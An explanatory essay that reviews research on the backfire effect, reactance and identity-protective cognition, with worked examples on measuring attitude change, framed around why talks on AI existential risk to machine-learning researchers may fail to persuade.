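# Backfire, Reactance and Identity-Protective Cognition as Explanations of Why Outreach Fails

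## How outreach can fail, and how a hardened opinion is measured

Persuasion research in psychology and political science studies how messages change what people believe. Much of it concerns sceptical audiences, such as voters who hear from the other party, parents who distrust a vaccine, or experts who hear a warning about their own field. Many researchers came to think that arguments often make such people hold their original view more firmly. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces this idea to a 1944 study of American voters, in which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet mentioned "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. Advocates of many causes now use the idea to explain why their outreach fails.

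Machine learning (ML) researchers, who build computer systems that learn from data, are one such audience. Some advocates try to convince them that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* is one host's outline for a session with this aim ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The host set out to argue that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, because many or most ML researchers already accept that people could do serious harm by misusing AI.

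In a similar hypothetical session, a speaker talks to forty researchers for half an hour and answers questions. Afterwards, five of them tell a colleague that they used to find the worry far-fetched and now find it silly. The organiser concludes that the talk made things worse.

The organiser may be right, but those five people's remarks have several possible explanations. They may have disagreed just as much before the talk, which only gave them an occasion to say so. Their opinion may have hardened, meaning that they moved further from the speaker's position than a comparable group that did not hear the talk. They may think the same about AI as before but think less of the messenger, the person or group the audience believes is behind the argument. And some may refuse to listen again, whatever they now think.

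People call all four of these outcomes failure, but they don't always occur together. A listener can find the speaker insufferable and still concede a point. The outcomes also need different measurements. Asking listeners about AI risk shows whether their opinions stayed the same or hardened, asking them about the speaker measures the messenger's reputation, and recording who comes back measures refusal to listen.

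Persuasion research offers three explanations for what happened in the room. The backfire effect is hardening caused by the argument or correction itself, supposedly because people who hear their belief attacked think up defences and end up surer of it. Reactance is the anger and counterarguing that arise when people feel someone is taking away a freedom, here the freedom to make up their own minds. Identity-protective cognition is reasoning that protects one's standing in a valued group, so a researcher would reject the warning because respected colleagues reject it. A rival account holds that people mostly move a little towards the evidence they hear, whichever side they start on, and that outreach fails for ordinary reasons such as weak arguments, distrust of the speaker or forgetting.

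The rival account can easily explain why listeners were unmoved, why nobody liked the speaker, or why the room was empty the following month. But it predicts that opinions rarely harden, so whether they do is important evidence for choosing between the accounts. Hardening is also the outcome that an organiser is least able to observe directly.

### What a comparison group adds

The organiser does not know what the five critics thought before the talk, what the other thirty-five think now, or what all forty would think if they had not heard it. A questionnaire before and after the talk would answer the first two questions, but the third requires a comparison with people who did not hear it.

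Suppose the organiser sends a random forty of eighty volunteers to the talk and the rest to a seminar on something unrelated. Both groups rate their opposition to the speaker's view before and after these sessions, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers mean more opposition.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the talk | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Did not hear it | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |

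Opposition rose by 0.2 among people who heard the talk and by 0.3 among people who didn't, perhaps because a newspaper ran an overblown story that week. The effect of the talk is the difference between the two changes, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it reduced opposition by a tenth of a point. Anyone who looked only at the first row would conclude that it backfired. The opposite mistake is also possible. If opposition had fallen from 3.0 to 2.9 among listeners and from 3.0 to 2.7 among the rest, the talk would have left listeners' opposition 0.2 higher than it would otherwise have been, even though opposition fell in both groups.

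Questionnaire answers do shift this much without any message. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and again three weeks later. One group read a correction of each claim after the first rating and the other read none. On an average claim, 24.03% of the people who read no correction raised their belief by two points or more, compared with 12.65% of those who read one. Without the uncorrected group, that 12.65% would have looked like people on whom the correction backfired.

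Their first experiment did not assign people to the groups at random, which weakens the comparison, but the second did and gave nearly the same result: 24.82% without a correction and 14.05% with one. (The paper's sentence prints these two percentages the wrong way round; its wording, its statistical test and its conclusion all require this order.)

Part of this movement is chance. Someone who happens to give an unusually low answer on Monday will probably give one nearer the average on Friday, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) illustrates this with thirty simulated people, subtracting 2.5 points from everyone's second answer as if a correction had worked on all of them. When the question was one that people answer inconsistently, those who had started low were still more likely to finish above their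 starting point, and a researcher without a comparison group would count them as cases of backfire. The same error can make a seminar look more persuasive than it was, since some of the most dismissive people there will later give answers nearer the middle whatever the speaker said.

The comparison group has to answer the same questions the same number of times, because being asked can itself change people's answers. In the 2022 experiments, belief in the false claims rose slightly among people who only read and rated them twice. Swire-Thompson and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since people tend to believe statements they have seen before.

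### The formal definition of backlash

Guess and Coppock, both political scientists, turned this reasoning into a definition. Their word is "backlash", and it matches hardening. They imagine that each person *i* has three possible answers to a question about some policy, where a higher number means more support:

- *Yᵢ*(pos), the answer after reading information in favour of the policy
- *Yᵢ*(neg), the answer after reading information against it
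- *Yᵢ*(control), the answer after reading neither

The effect of favourable information on that person is *Yᵢ*(pos) − *Yᵢ*(control), and the effect of unfavourable information is *Yᵢ*(neg) − *Yᵢ*(control). A person backlashes if the first effect is negative or the second is positive.

The definition of backlash compares a person's opinion after getting the message with the opinion the same person would hold at that moment without it. A rise from 3.0 to 3.2 therefore cannot show backlash on its own, because 3.0 is what the listeners thought last week, not what they would think today had they missed the talk.

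Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the outreach. Random assignment creates two groups that differ only by chance, so the gap between their averages estimates the average effect. Guess and Coppock stress that if this average has the wrong sign, at least some people must have backlashed, but some may still have done so if it has the right sign. If 80 people in 100 move half a point towards the speaker and 20 move half a point away, the average is 0.3 points towards the speaker even though 20 people backlashed.

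One partial remedy is to look separately at the people who opposed the message beforehand, since most theories of backlash predict it among them. The other is to compare the spread of answers between people who got the message and people who didn't. If a message moves people in opposite directions, answers should vary more among those who got it. Wider spread is weak evidence of backlash, though, since it also appears when everyone moves in the intended direction but some move much further than others. So experiments can show that backlash happens, and that it is uncommon, as Guess and Coppock conclude from their own three, but they cannot show that it never happens to anyone.

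### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Asking an audience whether a talk made them more or less worried about AI is the easiest way to measure its effect, but the answers can be badly wrong. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) showed this for questions about opinion change, and found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018.

Graham and Coppock told survey respondents about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment, and asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other respondents, chosen at random, took part in an experiment in which some read about Cornish with the accusation and some without it. The accusation changed Democrats' support by only 0.02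 points on a seven-point scale, but cut Republicans' support by 2 points. The survey was small, but the Republican drop is about six times its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance. Many people in both parties therefore misreported how the accusation affected them. Democrats' support may not have fallen because they had none to withdraw.

Graham and Coppock argue that respondents use the question about change to state their opinion of Cornish, which nobody has asked for. Consistent with this, fewer people reported a change when the survey let them state their opinion first. The four corrections in a later *Errata* note do not change the paper's conclusions.

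This error is easy to make in a seminar room. A researcher who says "that talk made me less worried" may mean only "I am not worried", and the five critics may have meant no more than that. Asking people what they used to think doesn't solve the problem, since they tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. It is safer to ask everyone for their current opinion and have the analyst calculate the difference.

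### Scales, leavers and subgroups

A questionnaire can also miss hardening. If sceptics have already ticked 7 out of 7 for opposition, the form can only record movement towards the speaker, so a talk that hardened their views would appear to have no effect. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, or a floor effect at the bottom of the scale. In Guess and Coppock's study of the minimum wage, supporters of an increase who saw one video for it and one against averaged 6.34 out of 7. Supporters who saw two videos in favour scored only 0.29 higher, while the same comparison among opponents showed a difference of 0.86. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap between these effects comes from persuasion and how much from the end of the scale. Finer measures help, such as asking for a percentage estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, or asking several questions instead of one.

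People who leave early cause a different problem. If thirty of the forty listeners stand at 3 on the opposition scale and ten at 5, the average is 3.5. If those ten walk out before the second questionnaire, the average falls to 3.0, and the organiser reports a success although nobody changed their mind. The ten may also never come to another talk, and the questionnaire doesn't record that failure.

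The effect of dropout on an experiment depends on when people leave. Guess and Coppock invited 1,500 people to the main part of their minimum-wage experiment and 1,170 took part, but they assigned the videos only after people had come back. The loss therefore affects whom the result describes, but it cannot make one group look better than another. In the three-week experiments, people could drop out after reading the corrections, so the share who returned matters more. It was 92% in the first experiment and 88% in the second. A voluntary seminar will rarely keep as many people.

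An organiser who finds that a talk had no overall effect may be tempted to look for one in subgroups, such as professors, people over fifty or those who work on robotics. If the talk actually affected no one and the organiser checks twenty unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one shows "significant" hardening is about 40%. Guess and Coppock warn against this kind of search, and they tested for differences between people with a single statistical model that included all the characteristics they had measured. Swire-Thompson and colleagues ask researchers to name their subgroups in advance, preferably in a public registration, and to label any they notice later as exploratory. These precautions are reasonable because reports of backfire come almost entirely from subgroups.

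### Effect size

An effect of a tenth of a point is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's answers usually vary. Researchers therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is an effect size in SDs, often written as Cohen's *d*, and it lets researchers compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale.

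On the seven-point questions in Guess and Coppock's experiments, the standard deviation (SD) was between about 1.6 and 2.3. If we take it as 2, the talk in the worked example had an effect of 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the exact middle of the group to above about 52% of it. An effect of 0.2 SD moves the same person above about 58%, and one of 0.5 SD above about 69%. People who saw two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage ended up 0.82 points above people who saw two against it, a difference of half an SD. In the three-week experiments, just rating a claim twice produced a familiarity effect of 0.2 to 0.25 SD.

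Detecting a small effect takes a large audience. A researcher who questions each person once needs about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD between them, and about 6,300 in each to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. Questioning people both before and after the talk lowers these numbers, sometimes by a lot, but a seminar with forty people in each group could still miss a modest softening or hardening of opinion.

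## The claim that counterarguments strengthen the beliefs they attack

The experiments that convinced many researchers of the backfire effect were much smaller. They still deserve careful attention, because their results were striking and came with a plausible explanation of how an argument can strengthen the belief it attacks.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, questioned 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 who held strong and consistent views, half for it and half against. Each student read about two fictional studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one supporting deterrence and the other contradicting it.

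For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result and rated how far it had changed their opinion on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read how the study worked and what critics had said about it, rated how well done and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and rated the change in their opinion again.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study in favour of deterrence 3.1 points better done than the study against it. Opponents rated the study against deterrence 1.8 points better done. The researchers had varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method cannot explain these ratings. At the end, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents that they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Psychologists use the term attitude polarization when people on opposite sides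 see the same mixed evidence and end up further apart.

The timing suggests that the two groups diverged because they had details to argue with. After the bare result, both groups reported moving with the evidence. The result in favour of deterrence shifted supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards the death penalty, and the other result shifted supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points away from it. The same study moved the groups in opposite directions only after they had its details. By then, supporters reported becoming 0.7 points more favourable to the death penalty even after the study that went against them.

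### What people do with an opposing argument

Counterarguments could strengthen the beliefs they attack if people read arguments for and against their beliefs differently, and there is good evidence that they do. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) report two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

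In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, to follow how people get from reading arguments to a final opinion. They found the 1979 result unconvincing because it relied on people's reports of their own change, so they measured opinions on gun control or affirmative action with six questions before and after the students rated four arguments for the policy and four against. The arguments came from real campaigners such as the National Rifle Association. Taber and Lodge asked the students to be fair and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

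Students who felt strongly or knew a lot about politics still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50%) longer on each argument they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote more about the opposing ones, and nearly all of it was disparaging.

Taber and Lodge tested whether opinions had become more extreme by predicting each student's final score from the first one. A slope above 1 means that people moved away from the middle. For affirmative action, the slope was 1.27 among the best-informed third of students and 1.30 among the third who felt most strongly, so their views had become nearly 30% more extreme. Among the third who felt least strongly, it was 1.02. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since it pulls the slope below 1. As the theory predicts,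 the students whose opinions became more extreme were mainly those who had rated the arguments most one-sidedly.

The main weakness is that everyone read arguments, so there was no comparison group. The slopes also come from groups of about forty people, and the gun control slopes met at best a looser 10% threshold for statistical significance.

Taber and Lodge's theory combines these observations into a mechanism:

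1. A message conflicts with something a person believes and cares about, and provokes dislike before any deliberate thought.
2. The person slows down and looks for objections, though friendly arguments get through with little scrutiny.
3. The search brings the objections to mind, along with other reasons for the original belief.
4. When someone asks for the person's opinion, the person draws on what is now in mind. If that favours the original belief more strongly than before, the belief has hardened.

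The reading times and the written thoughts support the second and third steps. The fourth is much more demanding. Suppose a person remembers three reasons for a belief and one against, so that 75% of the reasons favour it. A message adds two reasons against, and the person thinks up four new ones in reply. Now seven of the ten reasons, or 70%, favour the belief. If the person's opinion follows that proportion, it has softened despite vigorous counterarguing.

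For the proportion to end above 75%, the person would need more than six replies, because the ratio of replies to the message's points has to exceed the three to one with which the belief started. In general, if a person starts with *s* reasons for the belief and *h* against, takes in *m* points from the message and thinks of *c* replies, the belief hardens only if *c*/*m* is greater than *s*/*h*. If opinion instead depends on the number of reasons for minus the number against, four replies to two points are enough to harden the belief, since the difference grows from two to four. Counterarguing can therefore soften a belief, leave it unchanged or harden it, and we can find out which only by measuring the belief.

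### Corrections that seemed to backfire

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested this claim with a proper comparison group in *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the story also reported US weapons inspectors' finding that Iraq had neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor a programme to make them. All the students then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons.

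Among conservatives, 32% agreed after reading the uncorrected story and 64% after reading the correction. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler attributed the result to counterarguing. They doubted that distrust of the media could explain it, because people who distrust a report should ignore it, not move the other way.

In spring 2006 they ran three more experiments with 197 students. One repeated the Iraq test in a simpler form. Another corrected the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. The third corrected a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem-cell research. He had only limited federal funding for it.

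Nyhan and Reifler let the effect of each correction vary with ideology, which they scored from −3 for very liberal to 3 for very conservative:

effect of the correction = *b*₁ + *b*₃ × ideology

In 2005 they estimated *b*₁ at 0.240 and *b*₃ at 0.359, so the effect for a very conservative student was 0.240 + 0.359 × 3, or about 1.3 points on the five-point scale. The table gives the same calculation for all four experiments. A positive number means the correction increased belief in the false claim.

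| Correction | Very liberal | Centrist | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons, 2005 | −0.84 | +0.24 | +1.32 |
| Iraq's weapons, 2006 | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.93 |
| Tax cuts and revenue, 2006 | −0.45 | +0.15 | +0.74 |
| Stem-cell "ban", 2006 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.89 |

The tax correction backfired among conservatives. Of those who saw it, 67% agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The stem-cell correction worked on centrists and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals in either direction. The correction about Iraq, which had backfired a few months earlier, now reduced conservatives' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

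Nyhan and Reifler suggested several reasons for this reversal: the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, conservatives had come to see Iraq as less important, and the new question was simpler. They then looked separately at students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, and found that the correction failed among the conservatives in that group, though there were only eight.

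The 2005 experiment also included only 33 conservatives in total, and the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to about four of them answering differently. The table also shows a backfire in 2006 among very liberal students, who had no reason to defend Bush's case for war. Nyhan and Reifler did find a statistically significant effect of this kind among liberals who ranked other issues above Iraq, but noted that it was not clear in the raw answers. If a model fitted to two hundred students can produce a backfire where the theory predicts none, the one among conservatives could also be partly chance.

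The wording of the 2005 question may have contributed too. Students had to rate a statement that Iraq had the weapons but that Saddam Hussein "was able to hide or destroy" them before American forces arrived. The correction mentioned that he had destroyed his known stockpiles in the 1990s. Some students may have agreed more because they had just read about destroyed weapons, although this does not explain why only conservatives reacted that way. In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler removed the references to destroying weapons from both the statement and the correction, and the backfire disappeared.

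### Attempts to find the effect again

Psychologists went back to the death-penalty experiment first. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people judged essays in a biased way and reported diverging changes in their attitudes to capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no one who repeated the experiment, including Miller and colleagues, found polarization when comparing people's answers before and after.

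Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that researchers had been using "polarization" for two kinds of change. Some people move from a moderate view to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao regarded as genuine polarization. Others move from neutral to a moderate view, which they thought was better described as articulating a position. They found that genuine polarization occurs after people read mixed evidence, but not often. They also offered data suggesting that thinking about the topic is what changes people's views. This could explain some of the movement Taber and Lodge measured, since their students spent most of an hour thinking about two policies.

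Guess and Coppock reproduced the 1979 result and explained it in the same experiment. They gave 118 people the original materials, with one study on each side, and asked the original questions. After reading the detailed accounts, supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away, a wider split than among the Stanford students. But they had also randomly assigned other people to read two inconclusive studies. On a seven-point scale, supporters who read the mixed evidence ended up 0.19 points more favourable to the death penalty than supporters who read the inconclusive studies, and opponents ended up 0.06 points more favourable than the corresponding opponents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and if the mixed evidence had polarized people, opponents should have become less favourable.

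The 1979 students therefore probably made the error that Graham and Coppock found in polls, and answered a question about how their views had changed by stating which side they were on. The new experiment also found, as the 1979 study had, that people rated the study on their own side as better done and more convincing, but someone can consider a study weak and still move a little towards its conclusion.

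The rest of Guess and Coppock's evidence points the same way. They ran their gun-control experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, starting ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings about the subject were strong. Supporters of stricter gun laws who read evidence against such laws became about seven percentage points less likely to support them. In the minimum-wage experiment, supporters of an increase who watched two videos against it named a minimum wage $1.70 lower than supporters who watched one video on each side. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates of how information affected people who already had a view were in the direction of the information, and the exception was smaller than its standard error.

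Wood and Porter (2019) conducted the largest search for backfire, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. Over five experiments, they showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by American politicians of both parties, on 52 issues, with or without a correction. They had expected to find backfire. Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute's website, that they had originally planned to learn which issues provoked it in liberals and which in conservatives. They ran experiments during the presidential primaries and chose the most controversial people and statements they could find.

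No correction in the paper made people believe a false claim more firmly. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the paper's corrections had a statistically significant effect in the right direction on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. One of them addressed Donald Trump's claim that his tax plan would increase federal revenue, which closely resembles the claim about Bush's tax cuts whose correction had produced a backfire in 2006.

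An earlier version of the study, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, included one backfire effect. It concerned Iraq's weapons, as in 2005. According to Poynter's account of that version, the effect disappeared when Wood and Porter asked about the weapons more simply. Two teams have therefore found the effect with a convoluted question about Iraq but not with a plainer one.

Wood and Porter also suggested why the mechanism seldom reaches its last step. Most people tend to avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction, according to *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary of their work that Flynn and Li wrote for the Institute for Public Relations. This is consistent with the earlier experiments. Taber and Lodge's students had to rate every argument and knew that they might have to explain the issue to others, and even then the extra effort came mostly from those who were well informed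 or felt strongly.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues list eight studies that did not find backfire or could not replicate it, including Haglin's from 2017 and one from 2020 with Nyhan as its first author. Some evidence, mostly about vaccines, does support backfire. As Guess and Coppock note, Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting vaccine myths made people who were averse to vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a study of the flu vaccine the following year gave a similar result. But Wood and Porter point out that people accepted the correction in both cases. Their willingness to vaccinate fell even though their factual beliefs became more accurate, so the corrections did not strengthen the false beliefs.

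### Unreliable answers

If the effect is so rare, researchers may have kept seeing it because their questions were unreliable. A question is reliable if people whose opinion hasn't changed give the same answer when asked again. Researchers usually measure reliability by the correlation, *r*, between the first and second sets of answers, where 1 means perfect consistency.

Suppose a group answers the same question twice on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody changes their mind. If the answers have an SD of 2 points each time and the correlation between first and second answers is *r*, the differences between them will have an SD of 2 × √(2(1 − *r*)). This is 0.9 points for a reliable question with *r* = 0.9, and 2 points for an unreliable one with *r* = 0.5. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 1% of people will appear to raise their belief by two points or more on the reliable question,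 and about 16% on the unreliable one. If these people had read a correction between the two answers, that 16% would look like backfire.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested this idea on their 21 false claims, some of which people rated much more consistently than others. Apparent backfire was most common for the claims that people rated least consistently, and the association was strong.

Unreliable questions cause a different problem in an experiment like Nyhan and Reifler's, which asked students a single question about each belief, only once, and compared two groups. Inconsistent answers make the comparison noisier without biasing it, and a noisy comparison of a few dozen people can produce large differences by chance. Researchers are most likely to notice and report the chance differences that look like backfire. That would explain why, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues observe, backfire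 has turned up in different subgroups from one study to the next.

### Attitudes that people care about

Defenders of the effect can reply that most of these experiments did not test the attitudes that matter, since on Taber and Lodge's theory people argue back hard only when a message provokes a strong feeling. Taber and Lodge blamed the early failures to replicate polarization partly on dull arguments and partly on ceiling effects in single-question measures. Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq war may have been unusual or even unique because it combined intense feeling, years of argument and a very partisan administration.

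The reply has some merit. Although strong feelings about guns were common in the weeks after Orlando, researchers chose that issue and all the others, and many participants may have had no great stake in them. But if backfire only occurs when someone attacks one of the few beliefs a person cares about most, it can't explain why outreach fails with the many people whose disagreement is milder. Velez and Liu later tested the reply directly, with arguments about the issues that mattered most to each participant.

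Nyhan and Reifler's original claim was narrower than the one that became famous. They reported that corrections increased false beliefs "in several cases", expected people to change their minds when contrary information was clear and plentiful enough, and asked others to repeat the work with people who weren't students. They also didn't resist the new findings. Wood told Poynter that Nyhan had accepted his and Porter's paper for a conference panel Nyhan was chairing, and had sent them helpful notes.

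### Resistance without hardening

Backfire is rare, but many people still keep a belief after hearing good arguments against it. *Misinformation and Its Correction*, a review of the field, describes how researchers' views on whether backfire effects exist, and how large they are, have changed since 2012. It treats these effects separately from the continued influence effect, in which people go on relying on a false claim after a correction. It also cites a 2017 review in which Nyhan, Reifler and a colleague held that existing beliefs strongly affect how people respond to corrections. This does not imply that corrections strengthen the beliefs they target.

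Participants in several of the experiments above showed this kind of resistance. Liberal students believed there was a stem-cell ban about as strongly as before. In the gun-control experiment, neither kind of evidence detectably changed which specific policies people preferred, although evidence against gun laws reduced general support for them among people who had been in favour. Wood and Porter found that a correction made people's factual beliefs more accurate, but they found no difference in policy preferences between people who read it and people who did not.

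When sceptical listeners leave an organiser's talk with the same opinion, resistance is therefore a much more likely explanation than backfire. It would be better not to make arguments if they usually hardened opinion, but if they usually move people slightly or not at all, the organiser loses little by trying again with a better one, at least in terms of the audience's beliefs.

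## The claim that people resist being pushed

The corrections in those experiments mostly gave people information and left them to judge it. A speaker can also tell an audience what to think or do, and according to reactance theory, people resist this pressure whatever they think of the argument. The theory therefore predicts, unlike the backfire account, that the same argument will be more persuasive when the speaker puts it gently than when it sounds like an order. If that is right, an organiser whose talk failed may need to change the wording rather than the evidence.

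### From a threatened freedom to resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter by researchers who work on the theory, divides it into four elements: a freedom, a threat to it, the reactance that follows, and an attempt to restore the freedom.

In reactance theory, a freedom is something that people know they can do and feel capable of doing. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019), a review of the field, includes emotions and attitudes as well as actions, so keeping one's opinion is a freedom too. The theory predicts no reactance from people who never thought they had a choice, because they can't feel that a message is taking it away.

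A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise. A ban removes the freedom, while advice only puts pressure on it. Even a favour can be a threat if the recipient feels obliged to return it. Any attempt to persuade people puts some pressure on them, so nearly all outreach is a threat to some degree.

Reactance is the motivation to get the freedom back. The most direct way is to do what the message opposes, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21, making them too young to drink legally. A student who resents an anti-drinking poster may also respond indirectly, without drinking more, by liking drinking better, seeking out friends who binge, denying that bingeing is a problem, or deciding that whoever made the poster is a fool.

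Only some of these reactions would show up as hardening, since contempt for the poster's maker need not change the student's opinion of drinking.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the threatened freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more severe. Experiments support the prediction about severity, and people also tend to oppose a message more when they can see that it is meant to persuade them. Brehm also expected reactance to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but few researchers have tested this and at least one test did not support it.

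People also differ in how much reactance they show. Researchers measure a general tendency towards reactance with statements such as "I resist the attempts of others to influence me". In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message that made Covid-19 vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one that made it voluntary, but only among people with a strong general tendency towards it. In another, a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. People who had felt uncertain showed no more reactance to it than to a supportive message.

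The theory is less clear about what happens when a second message follows soon after the first. Some of its proponents describe a "decoy" effect, in which people vent their irritation on the first message and are then easier to persuade. Others describe a "reactive spiral", in which the first message makes people more easily irritated by the next. Both could be true, depending on whether the first irritation has worn off. But unless researchers check whether it has before they send the second message, they can use the theory to explain either result afterwards.

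### Measuring anger and counterarguing

Brehm and his co-author wrote in 1981 that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. According to Reynolds-Tylus, it became too common to blame reactance whenever an appeal failed. That reasoning is circular, because the failure is both the thing to explain and the only evidence for the explanation. An organiser who says the audience "just got defensive" is reasoning the same way.

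In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran two experiments, on flossing and on student drinking, to compare four descriptions of reactance: counterarguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects on persuasion, and a mixture of the two whose effects can't be separated. The mixture, now known as the intertwined model, fitted the data best. Rains and Turner later tested a fifth possibility, that people get angry first and then think up counterarguments, and the intertwined model still fitted better.

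Dillard and Shen asked people to rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants also wrote down their thoughts, and assistants counted the negative ones about the message. Many later studies instead ask people how negative their thoughts were. Separate questions measure perceived threat, such as whether the message "tried to make a decision for me". Researchers need these questions because people can be angry about a message for reasons that don't involve reactance, such as bad grammar.

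Anger and counterarguing also appear in the backfire account, since Taber and Lodge's students argued back at length against claims they disliked. The two accounts differ about the cause, which is the argument's content in backfire and the pressure in reactance. A researcher who only finds that people argued back can't tell which is right. The best way to find out is to vary how strongly the message pushes while keeping its argument the same.

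### What forceful wording does

Experimenters usually compare a message that uses words like "must" and "should" with one that uses "perhaps" or "maybe". *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports a typical experiment from April 2021, involving 190 people in the United States who had not yet had a full course of a Covid-19 vaccine. Each saw a Twitter post that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One version said "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" and the other said "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible."

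Half of the posts also included a joke. Among those without one, the forceful version raised the perceived threat by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of threat went with 0.47 more on the reactance measure, where 1 is roughly one SD. Each extra unit of reactance went with an opinion of vaccines that was 0.54 points lower, again out of seven. Multiplying the three numbers gives the effect of the wording through this chain:

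0.94 × 0.47 × (−0.54) = −0.24 points

That is about 0.17 SD. The average participant still rated the vaccines at 5.98 out of 7.

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, examine the same chain. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results generally fitted the theory but varied a lot between studies, partly with the age, gender and type of participants. The second meta-analysis is covered in a news article, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), which reports that reactance was consistently but relatively weakly linked to less persuasion. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted.

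The other meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025), combined 33 studies and reported its results as correlations (*r*). Forceful wording was associated with more anger (*r* = .21), more negative thoughts (*r* = .17) and more reactance overall (*r* = .20) than milder wording. Anger (*r* = −.23) and negative thoughts (*r* = −.18) were both associated with weaker persuasion. Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference.

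If forceful wording weakens persuasion only by provoking reactance, the size of this effect is roughly the product of the two steps:

- using the figure for anger, .20 × (−.23) = −.046
- using the figure for negative thoughts, .20 × (−.18) = −.036

A correlation of −.046 corresponds to a difference of about 0.09 SD between readers of the two versions. An experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Even if anger and negative thoughts were entirely separate and their effects added up, the total would be about 0.16 SD.

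The calculation assumes that reactance causes the weaker persuasion. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so its effect on anger is causal, but they don't assign anger at random. People who already distrust vaccines are likely to be angrier about a vaccine message and to rate vaccines lower afterwards, which would produce a negative correlation even if the anger had no effect on their ratings. In that case the product overstates how much forceful wording reduces persuasion. But studies measure anger with only a few questions, and this imprecision makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the product could also be too small. The product is also an average over studies that differed considerably.

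The calculation also leaves out any advantages of forceful wording, such as clarity. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 meta-analyses that compared two ways of presenting a message, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The typical difference in persuasiveness was about *r* = .10. Intense language was no better or worse than milder language (*r* = .018, with a margin of error that includes zero), although intense language is not always commanding. Explicit arguments were slightly more persuasive than implied ones (*r* = .138), and messages that stated their conclusion were slightly more persuasive than those that left it out (*r* = .102). A speaker who softens a talk until nobody can tell what it claims may therefore lose more persuasiveness than the softening gains.

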